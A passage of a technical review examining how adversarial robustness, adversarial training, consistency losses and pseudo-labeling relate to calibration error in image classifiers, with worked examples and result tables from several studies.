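A correlation across images also doesn't tell a developer which of two networks to choose. In *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2023) asked whether a developer could make that choice using a network's robustness in place of its calibration. Their study covers 39,234 architectures, each trained on three image datasets, for a total of 117,702 networks. They addressed the robustness question only for the 6,466 architectures that differ in how their layers connect, whose robustness other researchers had already measured.

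Tao and colleagues computed Kendall's rank correlation between each robustness measure and ECE. This coefficient is the share of network pairs that the two measures rank in the same order minus the share that they rank in opposite orders. It runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no association.

Among the 1,000 most accurate networks on CIFAR-10, all the robustness measures correlated strongly with ECE, including accuracy under attack and accuracy on corrupted images. Among the 4,000 most accurate, most of these correlations disappeared, but ECE still correlated strongly with accuracy under projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly moves the input a small step in the direction that raises the loss. Tao and colleagues conclude that robustness in general can indicate calibration only among accurate networks.

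Plain accuracy followed the same pattern. Its correlation with ECE was strong among the best 1,000 networks but vanished in the wider group. The robustness measures may therefore have correlated with ECE largely because robust networks were also accurate, and accuracy limits how overconfident a network can be. Searches for accurate architectures in this collection found networks with about 94% accuracy and an ECE of about 4%. At that accuracy, overconfidence can produce an ECE of at most 6%. Accuracy can't explain the result for PGD, because that correlation persisted in the wider group. Distance to the boundary is a possible cause, but the study did not isolate it.

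Even where the correlation holds, it may be of little use to a developer who plans to apply temperature scaling. Tao and colleagues found almost no correlation on CIFAR-10 between a network's ECE before and after scaling, so a robustness measure that predicts the first may not predict the second. Architectures that ranked well for calibration on CIFAR-10 also did not tend to rank well on CIFAR-100. Among the 1,000 most accurate architectures, the calibration rankings on CIFAR-10 and on a reduced version of ImageNet were negatively correlated. A robustness test on one dataset therefore cannot show that an architecture is well calibrated in general.

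### Adversarially trained networks and their counterparts

That study varied the architecture, so it cannot show the effect of robustness training. Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) came closer to doing so in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*. They compared each of 71 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, with a conventionally trained network of the same architecture. Of these pairs, 49 were for CIFAR-10, 17 for CIFAR-100 and 5 for ImageNet.

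On unaltered CIFAR images, the standard networks were highly confident in both their right and wrong predictions. The robust networks were less confident in both, but their confidence was higher on right predictions relative to wrong ones than the standard networks' was. Under PGD attacks, the standard networks became more confident when wrong than when right, while the robust networks did not.

The title's claim about overconfidence depends on a particular definition. Grabinski and colleagues define overconfidence $o$ as the average confidence in wrong predictions, and underconfidence $u$ as the average shortfall from 1 in right ones:

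$$o=\mathbb{E}[\hat P\mid \hat Y\neq Y], \qquad u=\mathbb{E}[1-\hat P\mid \hat Y=Y]$$

A perfectly calibrated network that gives every prediction a confidence of 0.8 has $o=0.8$ and $u=0.2$. Neither value is zero, although the network has no calibration error. The usual gap between average confidence and accuracy combines both quantities:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat P]-\mathrm{acc}=o\cdot\mathbb{P}(\hat Y\neq Y)-u\cdot\mathbb{P}(\hat Y=Y)$$

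In the example, this is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. Lowering all confidences reduces $o$ and raises $u$, so a lower $o$ alone does not mean better calibration.

This matters because adversarial training often lowers accuracy too. In one pair of ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10, the standard network classified 94.9% of the unaltered images correctly and the robust one 87.0%. The standard network could therefore be overconfident by at most 0.051 on average. If the robust network had a hypothetical average confidence of 0.75, it would be underconfident by 0.12. Its calibration would then be worse than the standard network's, even though its $o$ might be much lower.

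Grabinski and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks were consistently less overconfident, as they define it, but not always better calibrated, especially on unaltered images. They also suspect that these networks overfit to the kinds of attack used in training, and they consider five ImageNet networks too few to generalise from.

Their ECE figures also need caution. They report a mean ECE on unaltered CIFAR-10 images of 0.67 for the standard networks and 0.19 for the robust ones. The standard networks classified 76% to 96% of these images correctly, so overconfidence could produce an ordinary ECE of at most 0.24. A mean of 0.67 doesn't fit the usual definition for such confident networks, and comparing it with the ECE in other studies would be unsafe.

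Lower confidence did not make it easier to tell right predictions from wrong ones on unaltered images. This is commonly measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. For one architecture, the AUC was 0.896 with standard training and 0.852 with a form of adversarial training. For another, it was 0.933 and 0.885. Averaged over all pairs, standard and robust networks performed similarly on unaltered images, but the robust networks did clearly better on images altered by projected gradient descent (PGD), an adversarial attack.

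The pairs also differ in more than adversarial training. Some robust networks had extra training data that their counterparts did not. In one CIFAR-10 pair, the robust network was more accurate, at 92.2% against 87.9%. The robust networks came from many research groups with their own training settings, while Grabinski and colleagues trained the CIFAR counterparts with a single recipe. Attributing a difference in calibration to adversarial training requires experiments that vary only this training.

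### Calibration and curvature during training

In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) tracked ECE and sharpness during training. Sharpness is the curvature of the loss, measured by how strongly the loss bends upwards when the weights move in the steepest direction. Robustness concerns changes to the input rather than the weights, but the two properties may still be related, since earlier research they cite found lower curvature in adversarially robust networks.

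They trained a small network with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10, using five optimizers. With gradient descent, ECE and sharpness rose together, peaked at about the same time and then fell. The table shows their correlation over the course of training, averaged across four learning rates.

| Optimizer | ECE on training images | ECE on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) | 0.84 | 0.97 |
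| SAM | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| AdamW | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Muon | 0.63 | −0.10 |

A high correlation over time is weak evidence of a causal link, because any two quantities that rise and then fall together will be highly correlated. The correlation also depends on the optimizer, since the test correlations for AdamW and Muon are near zero.

Morosini and colleagues also ran interventions, first comparing optimizers. SAM, which penalises sharpness directly, kept it lower than ordinary gradient descent did, but the ECE on training images peaked at a similar value. Muon, which evens out the size of updates in different directions, had a much lower peak training ECE, although it did not settle in flat regions. Reducing sharpness was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a lower training ECE.

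They propose a shared cause, the margin. This is the logit of the true class minus the highest logit among the other classes, so it is negative when the prediction is wrong. The robust margin $m_\varepsilon$ is the smallest margin that any perturbation of the input up to size $\varepsilon$ can produce. For $K$ classes they prove that

$$\mathrm{ECE}\le (K-1)\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-m_\varepsilon}\big]$$

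A similar bound holds for sharpness if the logits' sensitivity to changes in the weights is bounded. If nearly all robust margins are large and positive, both ECE and sharpness must be small. The ECE bound is uninformative when some predictions are confidently wrong. With two classes, if 1% of examples have a robust margin of −5, they alone contribute 0.01 × $e^5$ = 1.48, which exceeds the largest possible ECE of 1. Morosini and colleagues do not claim that their bounds are tight.

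The margin also helps explain why calibration on training images may not carry over to test images. Once the network classifies every training image correctly, its training ECE is the average distance of its confidence from 1. As confidence rises further, training ECE falls, but Guo and colleagues blamed this rise for overconfidence on new images. Muon was the extreme case, with a training ECE near zero and a high test ECE.

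A further intervention changed the training loss. CalMO, their new objective, adds two penalties to the standard loss: one on differences between the predictions for an image and for its attacked version, and one on the sensitivity of the margin to small changes in the input. Morosini and colleagues tested it on a 20-layer network with CIFAR-10, and report these test results:

| Optimizer | Accuracy, standard loss | Accuracy, CalMO | ECE, standard loss | ECE, CalMO |
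|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 75.2% | 80.1% | 0.081 | 0.056 |
| AdamW | 80.7% | 83.2% | 0.061 | 0.045 |
| Muon | 80.3% | 81.7% | 0.065 | 0.019 |
| SAM | 85.0% | 85.2% | 0.020 | 0.017 |

For SGD and AdamW, the gain in accuracy was larger than the fall in ECE. If the networks were overconfident, higher accuracy alone could explain the whole improvement in ECE. With Muon, accuracy rose by only 1.4 points while ECE fell by 4.6, so much of that improvement probably came from changes in confidence. The difference for SAM was smaller than the variation between runs. The penalty on attacked images alone lowered the average ECE for SGD, AdamW and Muon, but not for SAM. These results are the study's most direct evidence that training for stable predictions can improve calibration. However, they come from one small network, and the comparison includes neither temperature scaling nor a measurement of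 robustness.

### Model size and regularization as shared causes

Model size, like accuracy and distance to the boundary, could also produce these correlations, since the leading entries on RobustBench are often very large networks. Tao and colleagues found that as network size increased, calibration on CIFAR-10 first worsened and then improved. On the reduced ImageNet it worsened, and wider layers raised the ECE from about 3% to 8%. A comparison that mixes small and large networks could therefore show robustness and calibration improving together on one dataset and moving in opposite directions on another.

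Regularization, which constrains a network during training, may also affect both properties. Weight decay, a common form, keeps the weights small. In a linear classifier with logit $z=w\cdot x$, a perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ can change the logit by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|$. Halving the weights halves the logit and this maximum change. Confidence falls and the logits become more stable, but the distance to the boundary, $|z|/\|w\|$, stays the same and no predicted label changes. Weight decay could therefore make less confident models look more stable when researchers compare logits, without making their labels harder to flip.

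As with averaging, lower confidence improves calibration only in networks that start overconfident. The networks Qin and colleagues examined in 2020 were overconfident in every robustness group, and the standard CIFAR networks in the 2022 comparison were highly confident even when wrong. Hekler and colleagues found that newer ImageNet architectures are underconfident, so the older results may not apply to them. The 2026 work on curvature adds interventions and covers the whole training process, but it uses small image classifiers. None of these four studies measured a text classifier.

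## Experiments with adversarial training of image classifiers

Training the same architecture with and without adversarial perturbations removes many of the differences that complicate comparisons between published networks. In such experiments, adversarial training usually lowered expected calibration error (ECE) on corrupted images but usually raised it on clean (unaltered) ones. On attacked images, ECE depended on how long training lasted.

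### Clean and corrupted images

In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 in four ways, including standard training and two forms of adversarial training. One form limits the perturbation's $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the other limits its $\ell_2$ norm, which is its overall length.

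The fourth method, relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT), builds on LPIPS, a perceptual distance that compares two images by the activations they produce inside a network. Finding an image that produces a chosen set of activations takes a lot of computation, so RLAT perturbs the activations directly, in several layers at once.

The corrupted test images had 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. The last column gives the ECE on these images after temperature scaling, with $T$ chosen on clean images.

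| Training | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Clean ECE | Corrupted ECE | Corrupted ECE, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1% | 74.6% | 2.9% | 16.6% | 11.3% |
| $\ell_\infty$ adversarial | 93.3% | 82.7% | 3.9% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| $\ell_2$ adversarial | 93.6% | 83.4% | 3.7% | 10.5% | 5.8% |
| RLAT | 93.1% | 84.1% | 4.0% | 9.9% | 5.1% |

All three adversarial methods raised the clean ECE by about one point and lowered the corrupted ECE by about six.

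A general drop in confidence could produce both changes. Suppose a network is 95% accurate on clean images with an average confidence of 96%, and 75% accurate on corrupted images with an average confidence of 92%. If its confidence drops by five points on both sets of images, it goes from one point overconfident to four points underconfident on clean images, and from 17 points overconfident to 12 on corrupted images.

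The measurements do not fit this explanation. The best temperature on clean images was above 1 for every CIFAR-10 network, so even the adversarially trained networks were overconfident on those images. When a network is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so its average confidence is the sum of its accuracy and ECE. If these networks were overconfident in every bin, RLAT lowered confidence on clean images only from 98.0% to 97.1%, while accuracy fell by two points. On corrupted images it raised confidence from 91.2% to 94.0%, while accuracy rose by 9.5 points. Both changes in ECE would then come mainly from the changes in accuracy.

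Temperature scaling does not explain the improvement on corrupted images either. The standard network still had a higher ECE after scaling than the unscaled RLAT network, and scaling the RLAT network halved its ECE. Fitting the temperature to corrupted images might help the standard network more, but operators seldom have labelled examples of the corruption that will occur.

Lower confidence probably matters more when the training perturbations are large. With an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 1/255 of the pixel range, Kireev and colleagues reached the 82.7% accuracy on corrupted images shown above. With 8/255, the usual limit in robustness research, accuracy was 73.8%, slightly below that of standard training. ECE on corrupted images still tended to fall as the limit grew. Kireev and colleagues expected this because a classifier that gives every class the same probability is perfectly calibrated.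 Choosing the limit by ECE alone would therefore favour a less accurate network.

The averages also combine very different results for individual corruptions. Adversarial training with the $\ell_2$ norm raised accuracy from 47.1% to 83.4% under Gaussian noise, but lowered it from 88.5% to 77.5% in fog and from 76.4% to 63.5% under reduced contrast. If ECE improves and worsens with accuracy for each corruption, as it does on average, calibration got worse in fog.

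Results were weaker on ImageNet-100, which has a tenth of ImageNet's classes. RLAT lowered the ECE on corrupted images from 10.0% to 9.1% and $\ell_2$ training lowered it to 9.4%, but $\ell_\infty$ training raised it to 12.4%. After temperature scaling, the ECE was 6.4% for the standard network, 5.4% for RLAT, 6.5% for $\ell_2$ training and 10.9% for $\ell_\infty$ training. None of the methods raised accuracy on corrupted images by more than 1.3 points, so accuracy gains could do little to reduce overconfidence.

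### Clean images after training on stronger attacks

Training on larger perturbations can harm clean calibration more. In *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026), adversarial training with PGD lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.0% to 87.0% and raised ECE from 4.7% to 7.7%. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger increase in ECE on CIFAR-10, from 3.1% with standard training to 20.7% with adversarial training, and an increase from 3.7% to 9.0% on ImageNet. By contrast, *Soften to Defend* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that adversarial training reduced overconfidence on clean CIFAR-10 images and gave better calibration than standard training.

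The networks also erred in different directions. Chiron and colleagues measured the signed calibration error, which keeps the sign of each bin's gap between confidence and accuracy, and found their adversarially trained network overconfident by 7.6 points. The CIFAR-10 network of Emde and colleagues was probably underconfident, because small perturbations that raised its confidence without changing any label cut its ECE from 20.7% to 11.9%. Adversarial training therefore doesn't consistently raise or lower confidence relative to accuracy. Because each group trained its own networks, the results don't isolate the cause of the difference.

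Whether a network is overconfident or underconfident matters when an operator uses a confidence threshold to decide which predictions need human review. An operator who reads 0.9 as a 90% chance of being right will accept too many errors from an overconfident network and send too many correct predictions to review from an underconfident one.

### Overfitting to attacked images

Adversarial training can worsen calibration on attacked images if it continues for long enough, even though the network trains on such images. The network may classify nearly all attacked training images correctly while its accuracy on attacked test images falls, a problem known as robust overfitting.

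Yu and colleagues trained an 18-layer network for 200 passes over CIFAR-10. They divided the learning rate, which scales each weight update, by ten after 100 passes and again after 150. ECE on attacked images rose rapidly in the later part of training. The table compares the most robust saved version of the network (the best checkpoint) with the final one. It also shows results for their remedy, self-guided label refinement (SGLR). The white-box attack uses the network's gradients, unlike the black-box attack.

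| Measure | Ordinary, best | Ordinary, final | SGLR, best | SGLR, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 80.7% | 82.4% | 82.9% | 83.0% |
| Accuracy, white-box attack | 50.7% | 41.4% | 56.4% | 55.9% |
| ECE, white-box attack | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| ECE, black-box attack | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Between the best checkpoint and the end of ordinary adversarial training, white-box accuracy fell by 9 points and ECE rose by 25. If the network was overconfident throughout, most of the rise in ECE must come from higher confidence. On that assumption, adding ECE to accuracy gives an average confidence of about 0.69 at the best checkpoint and 0.84 at the end. These figures are rough because accuracy was measured with a 20-step attack and ECE with a 10-step attack. They are consistent with another observation by Yu and colleagues, that confidence grew in both wrong and right predictions.

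Yu and colleagues' explanation concerns the training labels. When an attack alters a picture of a cat, adversarial training still labels it "cat" with a probability of 1, even though the altered picture may be ambiguous. They argue that late in training, a network can fit such labels only by memorising individual examples. They support this by analogy with training on mislabelled data, where the gradient of the loss also keeps growing once memorisation begins. Their estimate of the label information in the weights also rose, although it relies on simplifying assumptions.

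SGLR replaces these labels with softer targets that draw on the network's own earlier predictions. Let $\tilde p_t$ be a running average of the predictions for an image and its attacked version. The target is

$$y = r\,\tilde p_t + (1-r)\,y_{\text{hard}}$$

where $y_{\text{hard}}$ gives the labelled class a probability of 1 and $r$ sets the degree of softening. If the running average is 0.60 for "cat" and 0.30 for "dog", and $r$ is 0.2, the target is 0.92 for "cat" and 0.06 for "dog". Ordinary label smoothing would give "dog" no more than "truck". The averaging also keeps some influence from earlier predictions, which the network made before its confidence grew.

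Under the white-box attack, accuracy fell from the best checkpoint to the final one by 9.3 points with ordinary targets, 4.8 with label smoothing and 0.5 with SGLR. Yu and colleagues also gave 40% of the training images random labels. A network with ordinary targets eventually fitted nearly all of them, while with SGLR the training accuracy stayed below 60%, the share of labels left untouched. Too much softening lowers clean accuracy, which was 69.1% with $r=0.8$ and 82.4% without softening.

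Early stopping already avoids much of the damage to calibration, so the ordinary network's best checkpoint is the more demanding comparison. Compared with that checkpoint, SGLR lowered ECE from 0.18 to 0.11 under white-box attack but raised it from 0.07 to 0.20 under black-box attack. Underconfidence may explain the increase, because a weaker attack leaves more predictions correct while softened targets keep confidence low, but Yu and colleagues do not report whether the network was overconfident or underconfident. They acknowledge that it is still not well calibrated.

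### Attacks that change only the confidence

An attacker can also damage calibration without changing any predicted labels. Suppose a network classifies 100 images with a confidence of 0.8 each and gets 80 right, so its ECE is zero. An attacker then perturbs the images so that confidence falls to 0.6 in the 80 correct predictions and rises to 0.95 in the 20 wrong ones. The network is now most confident in its mistakes, and its ECE is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.51. Accuracy remains 80%, so monitoring accuracy alone would not reveal the attack.

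Emde and colleagues tested several such attacks, all of which had to leave the predicted class unchanged. Two raise or lower the confidence of every prediction. A third lowers the probability of the true class, which reduces confidence in correct predictions and tends to increase it in wrong ones, as in the example. The table gives the ECE in percent, computed with bins of equal size. The perturbation limit is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 2/255 for ImageNet.

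| Dataset and training | No attack | Confidence raised | Confidence lowered | True class lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 3.1 | 5.2 | 11.9 | 18.8 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 20.7 | 11.9 | 25.6 | 23.5 |
| ImageNet, standard | 3.7 | 23.7 | 25.2 | 47.2 |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 9.0 | 0.9 | 13.5 | 11.6 |

Attacks raised the ECE less after adversarial training on both datasets. On ImageNet, the worst of these attacks added 43.5 points to the standard network's ECE and 4.5 points to the adversarially trained network's, which left the adversarially trained network with a much lower ECE under attack. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network had a higher ECE under attack than the standard network (25.6% compared with 18.8%) because its ECE was already 20.7% before the attack. A classifier's calibration can therefore be stable under attack but poor throughout.

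Emde and colleagues give credit lending as an example of the harm. A lender may set interest rates from a model's estimated risk of default. Protecting only the predicted label doesn't protect these rates, because changing the model's confidence can make loans too cheap or too expensive. An attacker could also cause miscalibration that the lender would detect in its own monitoring, forcing it to withdraw the model.

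### Bounds on calibration under attack

Testing particular attacks can't rule out a more damaging one, so certification aims to prove a limit that holds for every perturbation up to a chosen size, or radius. Emde and colleagues start from randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and combines the results. Earlier research had shown that, apart from a small statistical chance of failure, this method guarantees that perturbations within a certain radius cannot change an image's predicted class or move the confidence below a lower limit $l_n$ or above an upper limit $u_n$.

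Neither guarantee covers calibration, but for the Brier score the extension is simple. Emde and colleagues compare the confidence in each prediction with 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. Because the attacker cannot change the predicted class, the worst case is the lowest permitted confidence for every right prediction and the highest for every wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS}_{\max}=\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{\text{right}}(1-l_n)^2+\sum_{\text{wrong}}u_n^2\Big]$$

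In the example of 100 images, if an attack within the radius can move each confidence of 0.8 by at most 0.1 in either direction, the Brier score is 0.16 without an attack and at most 0.8 × 0.3² + 0.2 × 0.9² = 0.234 with one.

ECE has no such formula, because an attacker can also move predictions between bins. Suppose there are two bins, divided at 0.75. Half the predictions are correct, and the attacker can set their confidence anywhere from 0.60 to 0.80. The other half are wrong, with a range from 0.50 to 0.70. The Brier score is highest when the correct predictions have confidence 0.60 and the wrong ones 0.70. All the predictions then fall into the lower bin, where the average confidence is 0.65 and the accuracy is 0.50, so the ECE is only 0.15. Raising the correct predictions to 0.76 moves them into the upper bin. The gap between confidence and accuracy is then 0.24 in the upper bin and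 0.70 in the lower, so the ECE rises to 0.47, even though the Brier score improves from 0.325 to 0.274.

Finding the maximum ECE therefore means choosing a bin for each prediction and a confidence within that bin, subject to the limits. Emde and colleagues write this as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and solve it approximately. Their solver found calibration errors up to about 0.2 higher than those found by a search that replaces ECE with a smooth substitute. The solver can still miss the maximum, so its result is an estimate of the worst case, whereas the Brier bound is proven. As the example shows, part of a large worst-case ECE may arise because the bins separate predictions whose errors would otherwise cancel.

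### Training on calibration attacks

Emde and colleagues then used calibration attacks in training. Adversarial calibration training searches for the perturbation that most increases either the Brier score or the approximate worst-case ECE, rather than the classification loss. In both versions, the network learns to assign the correct label to the perturbed image.

They started from smoothed CIFAR-10 networks that had already been through ordinary adversarial training and continued training them for ten more passes over the data. The table compares networks with similar certified accuracy, the share of images whose correct classification is guaranteed at the given radius. The last three columns give the estimated worst-case ECE in percent.

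| Radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary adversarial training | Brier version | ECE version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.9 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 27.8 | 27.1 | 27.2 |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 49.3 | 41.3 | 42.2 |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 56.4 | 52.1 | 47.1 |

The gains were under one point at the two smaller radii and reached 9.3 points at the largest. The worst-case Brier score at that radius also improved, from 0.363 to 0.249, and binning cannot explain this improvement. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because Emde and colleagues tried 16 settings for each starting network and compared the best results. However, they report that further ordinary adversarial training did not achieve the same calibration.

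After the improvement, an attacker at the largest radius could still cause an estimated ECE of 47%. On ImageNet the gains were only one to two percent. All these figures measure the worst case among predictions with certified labels, so they do not show whether calibration on clean images improved.

### Lowering or raising confidence near training images

Other methods change the confidence that a network learns to give perturbed images. Confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), which Stutz, Hein and Schiele proposed in 2020, trains the network to have low confidence on adversarial examples, so a low score can warn the operator of a possible attack. According to *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (Cheng, Modi and colleagues, 2025), CCAT also gives good calibration under attack, because the network's confidence and accuracy are both low.

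A network can have this kind of calibration without being robust, because even one that only guesses is calibrated if its confidence is as low as its accuracy. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, CCAT had the smallest calibration error under a PGD attack, while ordinary PGD training was among the most accurate methods.

CCAT addresses only overconfidence, and Cheng and colleagues found it more sensitive than PGD training to attacks that lower confidence. They propose inverse adversarial training to address underconfidence. Its attack perturbs the image to minimize confidence while keeping the prediction correct. In one example, a barely visible change to a photograph of a Samoyed reduced a network's confidence from 40.1% to 2.3%, though the predicted label remained correct.

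The attack minimises a sum of two losses. One is small when the true class has a high probability, and the other, with weight $\lambda$, is small when all $K$ classes have equal probability. At the minimum of the sum, the true class has probability

$$p_{\text{true}}=\frac{1+\lambda/K}{1+\lambda}$$

With ten classes and $\lambda=5$, the true class has probability 0.25 and each of the other classes has 0.083. The true class is still the most likely, but only by a small margin. A larger $\lambda$ lowers the confidence further and makes it more likely that the attack, which only approximates the minimum, will change the label by accident. Training on these images with their correct labels then teaches the network to keep its confidence high.

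Cheng and colleagues also combined inverse training with PGD adversarial training. They report that the combination was as robust to PGD attacks as PGD training alone, and about as robust as inverse training alone to attacks that lower confidence. Inverse training alone gave partial protection against PGD attacks.

Inverse adversarial training is a plausible mechanism, but the evidence for these claims is weak. The manuscript is unfinished, with two results tables that contain no numbers, and it reports neither ECE nor accuracy on clean images. Its calibration measure sums signed gaps, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. The formula subtracts confidence from accuracy, so overconfidence should be negative, but the text describes positive values as overconfidence.

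### Choosing a Lipschitz constant by calibration

Lipschitz Scaling Training (LiST) has better documented results and makes the relation between robustness and confidence explicit. Chiron and colleagues use networks whose layers limit how fast the logits can change. A network $f$ is $L$-Lipschitz if

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|_2\le L\,\|x-x'\|_2$$

for all inputs $x$ and $x'$. If the logit of the correct class exceeds the next highest by a margin $M$, no perturbation shorter than $M/(\sqrt{2}L)$ can change the label. This gives every correct prediction a certified radius without any search for attacks.

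Both $L$ and the temperature $T$ affect the scale of the logits, and therefore confidence. Dividing the logits of a trained network by $T$ turns an $L$-Lipschitz network into an $L/T$-Lipschitz one, but it also divides the margin by $T$, so the certified radius stays the same. Changing $L$ during training, however, makes the network learn other features to fit the data. With a tight limit on $L$, the network cannot make sharp transitions between classes and tends to become underconfident.

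LiST uses the temperature to find a suitable limit. It sets aside 10% of the training data, and after each pass over the rest it computes the best temperature on this held-out part and updates the limit:

$$L \leftarrow L/T$$

If $L$ is 40 and the best temperature is 1.25, the network is overconfident, so $L$ is divided by 1.25 and falls to 32. If the temperature is below 1, the same rule raises the limit. Training continues until $L$ settles. A second phase then keeps $L$ fixed and adds the held-out data to the training set. On CIFAR-10, runs with starting values of $L$ anywhere from 0.01 to 10 all ended at about 35, within 3% of one another.

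The table shows results on clean CIFAR-10 images and accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, at an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5. A positive signed error means overconfidence. Focal loss is a training loss intended to reduce overconfidence.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ECE | Signed error | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.0% | 4.7% | +4.7 | 0.3% |
| Focal loss | 93.1% | 1.7% | +1.6 | 0.1% |
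| PGD adversarial training | 87.0% | 7.7% | +7.6 | 61.9% |
| Fixed $L=1$ | 63.1% | 23.0% | −23.0 | 47.5% |
| Fixed $L=4$ | 78.2% | 13.5% | −13.5 | 51.8% |
| Fixed $L=16$ | 85.5% | 3.2% | −3.2 | 46.1% |
| Fixed $L=32$ | 86.7% | 1.6% | +1.5 | 41.9% |
| Fixed $L=128$ | 88.6% | 5.5% | +5.5 | 32.8% |
| LiST | 86.6% | 0.8% | −0.2 | 43.3% |
| LiST, larger margin | 76.9% | 1.2% | +0.1 | 53.0% |

The networks with fixed limits give the clearest evidence on whether the two properties improve together. Tightening $L$ from 128 to 32 raised accuracy under attack by nine points and lowered ECE from 5.5% to 1.6%. Tightening it further to 4 added another ten points but raised ECE to 13.5%. Tightening $L$ therefore improved calibration while the network was overconfident and harmed it once the network became underconfident, as theory predicts for averaging.

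LiST stops near the point where the direction changes, so it does not maximise robustness. A developer who wants more robustness can require a larger margin in the training loss, as in the last row. This kept ECE low and raised accuracy under attack by about ten points, but lowered clean accuracy by about ten points. By contrast, the focal loss network has an ECE of 1.7% but almost no robustness.

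Chiron and colleagues compare all methods without temperature scaling, which favors LiST because LiST uses held-out labels to correct its scale during training. The PGD network's signed error is almost equal to its ECE, so the network is overconfident in nearly every bin. Temperature scaling usually corrects this kind of error well, and it would preserve the network's 61.9% accuracy under attack, which is well above LiST's 43.3% at a similar clean accuracy. However, PGD training provides no robustness guarantee, whereas LiST certified the correct label for 34.5% of images at a radius of 36/255, or 63.1% with the larger margin.

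The exact ECE is also uncertain, because a separate set of results for the same CIFAR-10 setting gives 1.27% instead of 0.79%, and a certified accuracy of 25.8% instead of 34.5%. LiST may therefore be only slightly better calibrated than the network with a fixed $L$ of 32. On harder datasets, ECE remained low at 1.6% for CIFAR-100 and 2.1% for Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes. Accuracy on clean images was 57.3% for CIFAR-100 and 42.8% for Tiny-ImageNet, and accuracy under attack was about 21% for both.

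## Experiments with consistency losses and data augmentation

Unlike adversarial training, data augmentation and consistency losses mostly use random changes to an image, such as shifts, distortions and blends with another image. Many of these methods take the training target from the network's own predictions. In experiments on image classifiers, the effect on calibration depended largely on the training target. Hard targets, which put all the probability on one class, were associated with overconfidence, while blended targets often made networks underconfident.

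Suppose a network that distinguishes cats from dogs gives a slightly shifted photograph a score of 0.96 for "cat" and a heavily distorted copy a score of 0.60. Training could pull the distorted copy towards any of these targets:

| Target | Value for "cat" |
|---|---|
| Average of the two scores | 0.78 |
| Hard label with label smoothing of 0.1 | 0.95 |
| Score of the shifted copy | 0.96 |
| Score of the shifted copy, sharpened | 0.998 |
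| Hard label | 1 |

Sharpening is temperature scaling with a $T$ below 1, here 0.5, applied to the target. The sharpened score and the hard label both exceed the two original scores, so training towards either one raises the network's confidence, even though the training uses no true label for the photograph.

### Hard targets

Hard targets are common in semi-supervised learning, where a developer has a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, describe a simple method that later work has built on. For each unlabelled image, FixMatch takes four steps:

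1. It alters the image lightly, with a random flip and a shift of up to 12.5%, and computes the network's prediction.
2. If the most probable class has a probability of at least 0.95, it keeps that class as a "pseudo-label". Otherwise it ignores the image for now.
3. It distorts another copy heavily, with randomly chosen image operations.
4. It trains the network to assign the pseudo-label to the distorted copy.

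Training on the labelled images continues alongside. With only 40 labelled images, four per class, FixMatch reached 88.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

If the distorted copy has probability $q$ for the pseudo-label, its loss is $-\log q$. The gradient of this loss with respect to the logit of that class is $q-1$, which is negative for every $q$ below 1, so training always pushes the logit up. The loss does not depend on the true class. If the network has labelled a cat "dog", raising the probability of "dog" on the distorted copy from 0.70 to 0.99 cuts the loss from 0.36 to 0.01, just as it would if the picture showed a dog. The network therefore becomes more consistent and more confident in the wrong label.

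The threshold limits this harm only if the network is calibrated, in which case no more than 5% of the pseudo-labels are wrong. In *CalibrateMix*, Rahman, Mohan and colleagues (2026) found that on CIFAR-100 more than 13% of the unlabelled data had wrong pseudo-labels even late in training. This was true of both FixMatch and FlexMatch, a variant that adapts the threshold to each class. Fewer than 65% of the predictions with confidence above 0.9 were right.

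Mishra, Murugesan and colleagues (2024), in *Do not trust what you trust*, examined why this happens. They split the pseudo-labelled images by whether the network predicts the same class for the lightly altered and the distorted copy. If it predicts different classes, the pseudo-label can correct the prediction for the distorted copy. If it predicts the same class, the loss becomes

$$-\log \max_k p_k$$

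where $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$ for the distorted copy. This quantity is the min-entropy of the prediction, and the only way to lower it is to become more confident. After the early part of training, more than 80% of the images in use fell into this group.

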